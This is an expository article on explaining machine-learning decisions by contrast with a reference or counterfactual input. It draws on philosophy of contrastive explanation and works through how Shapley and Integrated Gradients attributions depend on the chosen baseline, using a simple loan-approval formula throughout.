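# Explaining a model's decision by comparison with a reference or counterfactual input

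## What it means to explain a decision by comparison

A machine-learning model takes a description of a case and returns a result, such as a label for a photograph, the next word of a sentence, or a yes or no to a loan application. The people affected by the result, and the engineers who fix the model's errors, often want to know why it gave that result in a particular case. Many methods explain the result by comparing the case with another one and reporting the difference as the reason. A person may choose the other case beforehand, such as an all-black image or an average customer, or a program may search through altered versions of the original case until it finds one that gets a different result.

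The methods come from computer science, but the idea that an explanation needs a comparison is older, and philosophers had already worked out much of what can go wrong with it.

### A lender and an applicant

One small example will serve throughout. A lender computes

f = income − 2 × debt − 40

with income and debt in thousands, and approves the loan if f is at least 0. An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 10. Her f is 50 − 20 − 40 = −10, so the lender refuses.

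The formula and the approval rule together are the *model*. Income and debt are its *features*, the separate pieces of information that make up an input. The number f is the *score*, written f(x) for an input x, and it determines the decision. This model is useful here because it is simple enough to understand without a special method. When two explanations of the refusal disagree, the disagreement cannot come from a hidden part of the model.

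The applicant may ask why the lender refused her loan. If she means "why refuse it rather than approve it?", a fair answer is that her score fell 10 short, and that another 10 of income would have made up the gap. But she may mean "why refuse me rather than my neighbour?" If the neighbour also earns 50 but owes only 4, his score is 2, and the answer is her debt. Her income no longer explains the decision, because it is the same as his. If she is instead compared with a colleague who also owes 10 but earns 70 and scores 10, the answer is her income alone.

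### Why this rather than that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. The first finding he lists is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the *fact* and the outcome that did not happen the *foil*. The foil is approval in the applicant's first question and the neighbour's refusal in her second.

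Speakers usually leave the foil out and trust the listener to guess it. In Miller's example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window", or "rather than let Michael open it". "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain that just as well.

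Philosophers call a related problem causal selection. Any event has many causes, but people pick out only one or two. Franklin-Hall, in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, notes that most philosophers since John Stuart Mill have thought that only a pragmatic account of this choice was possible. Germund Hesslow's chapter *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) gives a more structured account, in which we explain a difference between an object and a reference class. Hilton (1991) also credits Hesslow with the point that nobody can understand a causal question without its implicit contrast.

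In the standard example, an Indian peasant blames a famine on drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to stock food. Lipton observes in *Making a Difference* that both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries.

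The philosopher David Lewis proposed a test for whether a cause explains why a fact occurred rather than a particular foil. The cause must be one that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil happened. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to be among good friends does not, since he also had good friends at Oxford and the same wish would have been a cause of his going there. Lipton thought the test too easy to pass. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash but not of his going to Oxford, so it would pass the test, yet it would no longer explain why he chose one over the other.

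Lipton instead borrows from Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment. He looks for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis (a late complication of syphilis) only if Jones did not also have syphilis.

An explanation by comparison leaves out whatever the two cases have in common, however heavily the model weighs it. The applicant's debt lowers her score by 20 and is as much a cause of the refusal as anything else in the formula, but it explains nothing when she is compared with the colleague who owes the same amount.

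Lipton also listed questions his account did not settle, including what to say when the two cases differ in several ways and some of the differences work against others. Such cases come up constantly with models. For example, an approved applicant who earns 80 and owes 15, for a score of 10, earns more than our applicant but also owes more, so "what made the difference?" has no one-word answer.

The contrastive approach is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Lipton imagines a car that emits thick black smoke, and an evil genius who supplies a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and circumstances. The engine needs many of those circumstances to run at all, so removing one may stop the smoke only by stopping the car. Asking why the car smokes *rather than running normally* is far more likely to lead to the fault. In much the same way, a refused applicant is more likely to learn what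 to change by asking why the model refused them rather than accepting them.

There is psychological evidence too. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites studies in which people ask for contrastive explanations particularly when an event seems abnormal to them, and one in which users asked for them when an application's behaviour seemed inappropriate. Miller describes an eye-tracking experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which people judged whether one ball had caused another to pass through a gate. Their eyes followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision.

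None of this establishes that *every* explanation is contrastive, though Miller says so at one point. Lipton claims this only for "many" why-questions, and Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, distinguishes plain why-questions from contrastive ones. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, reject the universal claim. They argue that someone who asks out of curiosity how a fact came about wants an unbroken causal chain leading up to it and has no foil in mind; contrastive questions typically arise when something unexpected happens.

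They seem to be right, and the lender's formula supports them. "50 minus 20 minus 40 is −10, and −10 is below 0" fully explains how the refusal came about without mentioning another applicant or outcome. Calling "not refused" the hidden foil adds nothing, because, as Miller relates, Lipton showed that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. The weaker claim is enough here. People who question a model's decision have usually expected a different one, and when a model has millions of terms instead of three, a loan applicant can do very little with the full calculation.

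### The closest world in which the lender says yes

The neighbour and the colleague are real people whose files the lender has, but "Why refuse rather than approve?" calls for a comparison with something that never happened. The usual tool for this is another idea of Lewis's, from his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). A possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The sentence "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true if C holds in the worlds where A holds and which are otherwise most similar to the actual world. "If nobody had struck the match, it would not have lit" is true because, in the most similar world where nobody strikes the match, it stays in its box. Worlds where somebody puts a lighter to it instead are less similar to the actual one.

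Lipton suspects that we often compare actual people as a substitute for comparing one person with himself in different circumstances. We would rather compare Smith with himself in a nearby world where he does not have paresis, but we cannot observe that world, so we compare him with Jones. With a model we can make the comparison we want, because anyone with access to the lender's formula can enter the same applicant with one number changed and read off the score.

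A *counterfactual*, in the sense that matters from here on, is such a changed version of the input, one to which the model gives a different, specified result. The applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 is a counterfactual: her score is exactly 0 and the lender approves. The applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 is another. The word "foil" stays reserved for the outcome, approval, which both of them share. (Miller draws nearly the same line, between a cause that might have been absent and an event that might have happened instead.)

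Which of these two is closer depends on how we measure the change. The change in debt is smaller in thousands, 5 against 10, but the change in income is smaller in proportion, since income grows by a fifth while the debt has to fall by half. Lewis's account requires a measure of resemblance between worlds, and the lender's formula does not supply one.

Counterfactuals also differ in direction. "If her income had been 60, the lender would have approved" runs forward, from input to result, and can be checked with a single calculation. "If the lender had approved, what would her application have looked like?" runs backward. Lipton, following Lewis on this point, considers backward counterfactuals much vaguer. If Johnson had not won the race, for example, it is unclear what would have been different beforehand. On Lipton's account, a specific foil reduces the vagueness by holding fixed whatever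 the two cases share. If the foil is the neighbour who also earns 50, income stays at 50 and only the debt can vary.

### Two ways to make the comparison

Methods for explaining models enter this problem from opposite ends.

One procedure compares the case with a *reference*, which can be a single input or a population of inputs. It divides the difference between their scores among the features, giving each feature a number. These numbers are called an *attribution*. Suppose the reference is the approved applicant who earns 80 and owes 15. Our applicant's score is 20 below his. Her lower income contributes −30 and her lower debt contributes +10. This is also a reasonable answer to Lipton's question about differences that have opposite effects. If the formula only adds and subtracts, dividing the difference takes only arithmetic, but if the model's features interact, the method needs a rule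 for dividing it.

The other procedure starts with the outcome the applicant wanted and searches for an input that produces it, usually one close to her own. It returns an application rather than a list of contributions, in this case one with the same debt and an income of 60. She can read it as advice if she is able to earn another 10.

Surveys often classify explanations by the question they answer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations of why a system reached an outcome, why it did not reach another, and how to get a better one. An attribution depends on a contrast even though it seems to answer only the first question, because every number in it measures a departure from the reference. A reader who does not know the reference therefore does not know which question the attribution answers. For example, "Income: −30" means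 little to the applicant unless she knows that she is being compared with the man who earns 80.

Both procedures allow many comparisons. Any application can serve as the reference, and infinitely many applications score 0 or more, such as an income of 60 with a debt of 10, an income of 50 with a debt of 5, or an income of 52 with a debt of 6. Each comparison yields a correct statement about the model, but the statements point the applicant towards different things. The formula doesn't determine which statement she should hear, so somebody has to choose, and it may well be the lender.

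A good comparison can also be hard to find. With two features and a straight line between refusal and approval, one can be found by hand. But an image model may take many thousands of numbers as input, and the boundary between results may not have a simple shape. An input that crosses the boundary must also describe a case that could exist. The lender's formula approves an income of 30 with a debt of −5, which scores exactly 0, but a debt can't be negative.

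## How the reference enters an attribution and changes the result

When a model's features interact, as they do in most models, an attribution needs a rule for dividing the difference in score between the input and the reference. Suppose the score is f = x₁ × x₂, and the input (3, 2) scores 6 while the reference (0, 0) scores 0. Changing only one feature from its reference value leaves the score at 0, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between them.

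Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients are two common rules for such cases. Both come from work in economics on sharing the cost of a joint project among the people who use it. Both measure how the score changes on the way from the reference to the input, but they use different paths.

### Switching features one at a time

Baseline Shapley switches the features one at a time from their reference values to their input values, and credits each feature with the change in the score when it is switched. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages them over every possible order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gave the method its name, but Lloyd Shapley published the averaging rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together.

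To write the rule down, call the input x, the reference r and the number of features n. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the score of a mixed input that has the values of x for the features in S and the values of r for the rest. With no features in S this is f(r), and with all of them it is f(x). Feature i then gets

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i switches after them.

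With two features there are only two orders, so the product f = x₁ × x₂ is quick to work through at (3, 2):

- From (0, 0), switching x₁ first leaves the score at 0, and switching x₂ then adds 6. In the other order x₁ adds the 6. Each feature gets 3.
- From (1, 1), which scores 1, switching x₁ first adds 2 and switching x₂ then adds 3. In the other order x₂ adds 1 and x₁ adds 4. So x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 2.
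- From (3, 0), x₁ already has its final value and its switch changes nothing. It gets 0, and x₂ gets 6.

The attributions always add up to the score of the input minus the score of the reference. This property is called *completeness*. Within any one order, each step begins where the last one ended, so the changes add up to the whole difference, and averaging over the orders preserves that total.

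The method's weakness is the amount of computation it needs. There are n! orders, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000, so for large inputs a program can only sample some of the orders.

### Moving all features together

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which moves every feature at once along the straight line from reference to input. At each point on the line it uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay put. Feature i gets

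aᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) ) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along the path, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from the reference to the input.

Averaging the gradient along the line from the reference to the input takes more computation than using the gradient at the input alone, but it can credit a feature that the input gradient misses. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the feature no credit, although nothing else could have raised the score. On the line from a reference of 0 to the input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second,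 so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole difference in score between the reference and the input.

Completeness takes three lines to derive. Let g(α) = f(r + α(x − r)) be the score at fraction α of the journey, so that g(0) = f(r) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) )

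By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the attributions, and therefore

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(r)

The proof requires a score that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, and neural networks built from the usual components meet that condition. Integrated Gradients cannot explain models made of decision trees, because their scores change in jumps. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the right total. This check can detect that the sum uses too few points, but it can't detect a bad reference, because the derivation works for any r.

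For the product x₁ × x₂, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give the same attributions from each of the three references. They differ if the score is instead the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients then gives the whole score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the reference to the input, while Baseline Shapley gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

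*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method that first runs a reference input through a neural network and records each neuron's activation, the number the neuron passes on. The choice of reference input therefore sets a reference activation for every neuron. DeepLIFT then runs the input to be explained and works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference from its reference activation among the neurons that feed it. For images of handwritten digits, the paper uses a reference of all zeros, which is the images' background. For DNA, it uses the expected frequencies of the four letters or averages over shuffled copies of the sequence.

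Shrikumar and colleagues also noticed that some methods use a reference implicitly. A popular shortcut multiplies each feature by its gradient at the input, which amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros.

### Four references with the same score

For a formula that only adds and subtracts, Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both attribute to each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its reference value. The table applies this to the refused applicant, who earns 50, owes 10 and scores −10, by comparing her with four people who all score 10.

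| Reference | Income | Debt | Income gets | Debt gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 60 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Typical approved applicant | 80 | 15 | −30 | +10 |
| The colleague | 70 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| A debt-free applicant | 50 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The gap is −20 every time. Her debt counts against her when she is compared with the average applicant and in her favor when she is compared with the typical approved applicant, because she owes more than the first and less than the second. Neither she nor the lender's formula has changed. Completeness holds in all four rows, so it can't be used to choose between them.

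The second row also shows how an attribution can mislead someone who reads it as advice. The applicant's debt has a positive attribution only because the man she is compared with owes more. Each unit of debt still lowers anyone's score by 2 points, so if she paid off 5 units, her score would rise to 0 and the lender would approve the loan. An applicant who sees "debt: +10" may instead conclude that her debt is the one thing she needn't worry about.

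A reference that scores 0 fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the inputs. In the product example, the references (0, 0) and (3, 0) both score exactly 0, but the first divides the score of 6 as 3 and 3, and the second divides it as 0 and 6. This weakens the argument by Sundararajan and colleagues that users can ignore a reference that scores close to 0 and read the attributions as a division of the score itself. They thought that for most deep networks "a natural baseline exists" (*baseline* is their word for the reference), such as a black image for a network that recognises objects.

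Sundararajan and colleagues also wanted the reference to carry no signal, because a low score isn't enough. Someone can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" drops to 0. If that photograph is the reference, the attributions may reflect the tampering. But for many features it is hard to say which value carries no signal.

### When a feature equals its reference value

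Integrated Gradients multiplies a feature's average gradient by xᵢ − rᵢ, the feature's value in the input minus its value in the reference. If the two values are equal, the attribution is 0, however steep the gradient. Baseline Shapley also gives such a feature an attribution of 0, because replacing a value with itself never changes the score.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels et al., 2020) illustrates the consequence with a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. The model predicts high risk for a patient whose blood sugar level is 0, and the user runs Integrated Gradients with the common all-zeros reference to find out why. Blood sugar gets an attribution of exactly 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

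The same thing happens in images. With a black reference, black pixels get no credit, even when they make up the object that the network has recognised. In one example, the network correctly labels a photograph of a killer whale, but the attributions fail to highlight the black parts of the whale. If the user picks a reference of another colour, pixels of that colour get no credit instead. The choice of reference also affects the method's test scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 on an ablation test with an all-zero reference image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

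Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge a defence of this behaviour. If the reference stands for the absence of features, then a feature that matches it is absent and should get no credit. This defence depends on the reference value meaning absence, but such values can carry information. A blood sugar of 0 is an alarming measurement, and the black of a killer whale is part of the whale.

A feature can get an attribution of 0 for two reasons. Both methods give 0 to a feature that the model never uses, whatever the reference. They also give 0 to a feature that the model uses heavily but that matches the reference, like the applicant's debt when she is compared with the colleague. A user cannot tell these cases apart from a single attribution and has to look inside the model or try a second reference.

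### What the uniqueness theorem leaves open

Shapley values owe much of their standing to a theorem. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
- a player who never adds anything gets nothing;
- two players who always add the same amount get the same;
- the shares in two games combined are the sums of the shares in each.

These are hard to object to, and people who use Shapley values to explain models often cite the theorem as a reason to trust the result.

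Sundararajan and Najmi think the theorem gives much less support than it seems to. It starts from the function v, which specifies what every subset of the players would earn. This makes sense for human players, because some can stay at home while the rest play. A model can't leave out an input in the same way. The lender's formula needs some value for the debt, such as 0, 5 or 15, and each choice produces a different v. The theorem gives exactly one set of Shapley values for each v, but it doesn't determine which v to use.

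*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the results can differ. Its example is a program that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and lifts well. The program treats the two features identically. For a man who lifts well, the method KernelSHAP assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting, while the method IME assigns 0.375 to each.

Both sets of numbers are exact Shapley values, and both average over many references. KernelSHAP draws the replacement values from the applicants, 90 per cent of whom are men in this example, so replacing one applicant's sex with another's rarely changes anything. IME draws them evenly from all possible combinations. A user who wants to know whether the program discriminates would get a very different impression from KernelSHAP's 0.05 than from IME's 0.375.

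Sundararajan and Najmi prove a uniqueness theorem for the model itself. One condition is that a feature's units must not matter, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Another is that if the score never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all the conditions. Replacing the second of these with a proportionality condition makes Integrated Gradients the only method instead. This condition requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero.

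Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can divide the same score differently. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the score is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the values, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. So even the method is unique only relative to a choice of conditions. These theorems take the reference as given, along with the model and the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) likewise states completeness for an input, a reference and a function together. Because a theorem of this kind holds for every reference, it can't be used to choose one.

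### A new reference as a new question

Merrick and Taly accept that attributions vary with the reference but deny that this is a defect. On their view, an attribution explains why the model scored an input differently from a particular reference. Changing the reference changes the question, so we should expect the answer to change too. The peasant and the official disagreed about the famine for the same reason, since the peasant was comparing years and the official was comparing countries.

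Merrick and Taly give an example using a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model rejected a high-income borrower with a predicted default score of 0.28. When they compared this borrower with all applications, the credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When they used only accepted applications, the three features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly consider the second comparison more apt because someone who asks why the model rejected an application has little use for a comparison with other rejected applications.

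The reply seems logically right. "Her debt counts against her" and "her debt counts in her favour" contradict each other only when the comparison is left out. Both are true if the first ends with "compared with someone who owes 5" and the second with "compared with someone who owes 15". Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, reach a related conclusion about whole families of methods. They trained a network to forecast a simple chaotic system with known equations, so they could derive the correct explanations independently of the network. They found that different families of methods measured different things about the forecast, so there was no single true explanation for all of them to approximate.

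But the reply justifies a particular attribution only if somebody wanted that question answered. Merrick and Taly therefore require the person who receives the explanation to choose the references consciously. In practice, this often doesn't happen. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the known problems with attributions to mathematical choices "that users rarely see", and list the all-zeros reference as one that many gradient implementations use.

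With that default, the lender's reference is an application with no income and no debt, which scores −40. Our applicant scores 30 points higher, with +50 from income and −20 from debt. The lender refused her, yet the largest number in her explanation is positive. The attribution correctly explains why she scored higher than a person with no income and no debt, but she has no reason to ask that. It doesn't explain the refusal, because the lender would refuse that person too. If the report she receives omits the reference, she can't even tell that the numbers come from this comparison.

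Sometimes a person deliberately chooses the reference for an explanation that someone else needs. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 per cent of her revolving credit. They compared her with two reference groups, keeping the model and her record the same. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in score when the reference was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Her use of revolving credit contributed most when the reference was passing applicants with payment histories more like hers, who used 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average.

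An applicant told that the main reason for her refusal was her delinquency may wait until it is older, while one told that it was her revolving credit may start paying down her cards. Regulation B, the American rule on the reasons lenders give for refusals, still leaves lenders a choice of reference. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, the methods it describes include comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and comparison with all applicants. The mathematics doesn't determine the reference either. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) discusses several candidates for credit refusals and states that "Any reference point will work for our methodology," which is true in the sense that the attributions will always add up.

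Even a sensible reference can hide what someone with a different question needs to know. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that the best reference for a refused borrower may be one that matches her on everything she can't change, such as her age, so that the attribution covers only what she can act on. Suppose a lender's formula deducted 10 points from every woman's score. If the lender compared her with an approved woman, her sex would get an attribution of 0, because both women have the same value for that feature. If the reference were an approved man, the attribution would be −10. The first comparison can help her decide what to do before applying again, but it can't show her that the formula penalizes women. If she knows which reference the lender used, she can ask for the other comparison.

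## Choosing a reference point or a reference population

A lender can compare a refused applicant with thousands of real people. The choice is less obvious for a doctor who wants to know why a network found a disease in a scan, because there is no scan of "nothing" to compare it with. Researchers have tried black images, averages, blurred copies, random noise, other patients' scans, and versions of the same scan edited to remove the disease. Each suits some questions and has a typical way of failing.

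### Single references

A reference of all zeros, which in most images means black, shows why the model scored an input differently from a blank one. It is easy to produce and suits inputs where zero means nothing is there, like the background of a handwritten digit. But in some medical data, values near zero can be a sign of disease. Manometry, for example, records the pressure along the oesophagus, and one sign of disease is the absence of normal pressure waves. The recording is then about as low as the reference. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that this suppresses the attributions where the disease is, just as a black reference hid the black parts of the killer whale.

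A black image isn't neutral for an image classifier, which still has to assign its classes probabilities that add up to 1, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*.

Comparing a case with the mean input, which has the average value of every feature, shows how the case differs from a typical one. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, describe a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which averages taken from the images gave better attributions than zeros. The mean is easy to understand for income and debt, but for other features it may describe nothing that exists. If home ownership is recorded as 0 or 1 and half of all applicants own a home, the mean is 0.5, a value no applicant has. The mean is also biased towards the most common class in the data, which is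 one reason Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, rejected it for slides of tissue.

A blurred copy of the input keeps the overall layout but removes the detail, so it helps show which details the model used. It works badly for large features, because a broad dark area stays dark after blurring and still matches the input. Random noise favours no colour, but each new sample gives somewhat different attributions. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* also lists the image at the greatest possible distance from the input, in which no pixel can match. Ordinary training images rarely contain heavy blur or noise, and Geiger and colleagues warn that a network's gradients may be unreliable on such inputs.

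Comparing the input with a real case that received the other decision, such as the applicant's approved neighbour, answers the question "why this case rather than that one?" The real case is plausible because it exists, but it may differ from the input in many ways that have nothing to do with the decision. For example, another patient's chest X-ray shows the ribs in slightly different places, and an image halfway between the two patients' X-rays does not show an anatomically possible chest.

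Morasso and colleagues argue that a neutral reference has to lie on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's result switches. The sign of an attribution then has a clear meaning, since a positive number pushes the case towards one result and a negative number towards the other. The difficulty is that a boundary has many points. These three applications all lie on the lender's boundary, 10 points above our applicant, and each divides the gap differently:

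- With an income of 60 and a debt of 10 as the reference, income gets −10 and debt gets 0.
- With an income of 50 and a debt of 5, income gets 0 and debt gets −10.
- With an income of 100 and a debt of 30, income gets −50 and debt gets +40.

Morasso and colleagues therefore add a rule for picking one boundary point for each input, and test it on synthetic data. A boundary point is also, by definition, a borderline case. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) cites experiments suggesting that people find such cases unnatural because they have no intuition for why one belongs on either side of the boundary.

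The remaining option is a counterfactual made from the input itself, such as the same scan without the disease. Comparing the two shows what made the difference in this case. Geiger and colleagues require the counterfactual to have a nearly neutral score, be plausible and stay close to the original. They prove that if a perfect counterfactual is used, one that differs from the input only in the features responsible for the result, Integrated Gradients attributes the result only to those features. They also prove an upper limit on the error from any other reference, and the limit grows with that reference's distance from the perfect one.

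These proofs support counterfactual references less than they seem to. A lower limit on the error does not guarantee a smaller error, and the proofs assume that the perfect counterfactual gives the correct attribution. In practice, a program has to generate the counterfactual, and the attributions may include whatever the program changed by mistake.

### Averaging over a population

Instead of relying on one reference, a user can average the attributions over many. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, did this for Integrated Gradients and called the result *expected gradients*. The population that supplies the references is the *reference distribution*, written D here. Feature i gets

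aᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + α(x − r) ) ]

E is the average over references r drawn from D and over fractions α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A program draws a reference and a random point on the line from that reference to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference xᵢ − rᵢ, repeats this many times and takes the average. Because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness for every single reference, the average satisfies it too:

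Σ aᵢ = f(x) − E[f(r)]

The attributions now explain the gap between the input's score and the average score of the population. The user has to choose a distribution D instead of a point. D could be all the training data, only healthy patients, or the input itself with random noise added, a common choice that *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes. If D contains only one input, the formula reduces to Integrated Gradients.

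Averaging over a reference population can change the question without anyone noticing. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with analysts who run a forecast twice and want to know why the results differ. If they replace the first run with a population of plausible first runs, the attributions explain the gap between the second run and an average forecast instead of the gap between the two runs.

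The average score can also differ from the score of the average input. Take f(x) = x² and a population in which x is equally often −1, 0 or 1. The mean input is 0, which scores 0, but the mean score is 2/3 because the three inputs score 1, 0 and 1. An input of 0 therefore gets an attribution of 0 when compared with the mean input but −2/3 when compared with the population, because it has the lowest possible score despite being the average input. An input of 1 gets 1 and 1/3, respectively. For a formula that only adds and subtracts, such as the lender's, the mean input and the whole population give the same attributions.

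Averaging over a reference population can hide a feature's effect because opposite contributions cancel. If the lender averages over the typical approved applicant and the average applicant, the +10 and −10 for our applicant's debt average to 0, although her debt mattered in both comparisons.

### Only cases with an ordinary score

A population can have an average score of 2/3 even if nobody in it scores 2/3. In the working paper *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) proposes averaging only over real cases that each score close to the population's average, which he calls the neutral prediction, f₀. His reference distribution is the data restricted to cases with f(r) = f₀, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f₀.

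Few cases in a real data set score exactly f₀, so Hentschel uses an approximation. His program selects a fixed number of training cases, for example 100, whose scores are closest to f₀. Their average score may still be slightly too high or too low, so the program shifts the selection up or down the scale of scores until the average is as close to f₀ as possible. It can then pass these cases to the standard software for Shapley values without changing the method.

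He tests the idea on the formula f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean score is 2, but the score at the mean input is only 1. The table gives his attributions, averaged over a million inputs.

| Reference | Average score of reference | x₁ gets | x₂ gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One artificial input that scores 2 | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
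| 100 random cases | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 real cases that score near 2 | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The artificial input has the right score but an unusual combination of values, and this affects its attributions. The selected cases have a higher x₂ than the population, because a case with an ordinary x₁ near 0 needs an x₂ of about 1 to reach a score of 2. An ordinary x₂ therefore counts against most inputs. If the reference were the whole population, both averages would be 0. Hentschel thinks averaging over the whole population hides useful structure, but it is a fair reference for someone who wants to know how a case differs from the rest.

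On small images of handwritten digits, the selected cases were closer to the neutral prediction than 100 random images, with a gap of 0.16 rather than 0.27. The program chose the cases to minimise that gap, so this isn't independent evidence that the explanations are better. Hentschel also found that explanations using two random sets of 100 images shared only about 92 per cent of their ten most important pixels. His selection gives the same result every time, which makes an explanation easier to reproduce, but so does a black image.

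The proposal works poorly when few cases score near the average. In the x² example, no case scores the average, 2/3. The closest cases are −1 and 1, which both score 1, and a band wide enough to include 0 includes the whole population. Hentschel recommends reporting any gap that remains. He also allows replacing the average with another score, such as a decision threshold. That would suit our applicant better, because she wants to know why she fell below 0, regardless of the average.

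### References that depend on the case

Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, also want references near the decision, but they generate counterfactuals instead of using real cases. Their method, counterfactual SHAP, finds a set of counterfactuals for the input and calculates Shapley values with that set as the reference population. They argue that the usual choice of population is arbitrary and gives people little guidance on which way to change a feature. Counterfactuals resemble the applicant, so she is more likely to be able to make the changes they require.

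Suppose the program returns two counterfactuals for our applicant, one with an income of 60 and one with a debt of 5. Averaging over both gives income and debt −5 each. If the program returned the higher income three times as often as the lower debt, income would get −7.5 and debt −2.5. The program that generates the counterfactuals therefore determines the reference distribution, which in turn determines the explanation. Hentschel adds that realistic cases are hard to generate when there are many features.

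Tran and colleagues draw five to ten references at random for each image but give them unequal weights. For each reference, they calculate the attributions and then remove the highest-ranked pixels from the image until the network's score has fallen by half. The fewer pixels this takes, the more weight the reference gets. With the network ResNet50, the weighting improved the result on a deletion test from 0.045 to 0.029, where lower is better. But the deletion test measures how fast the score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed, which is almost the same measure used to set the weights. On a more independent test, which measures how well the attributions overlap with human outlines of the object, the result rose from 0.390 to 0.447, where higher is better. The weights differ from image to image, so two images explained this way no longer share a comparison population.

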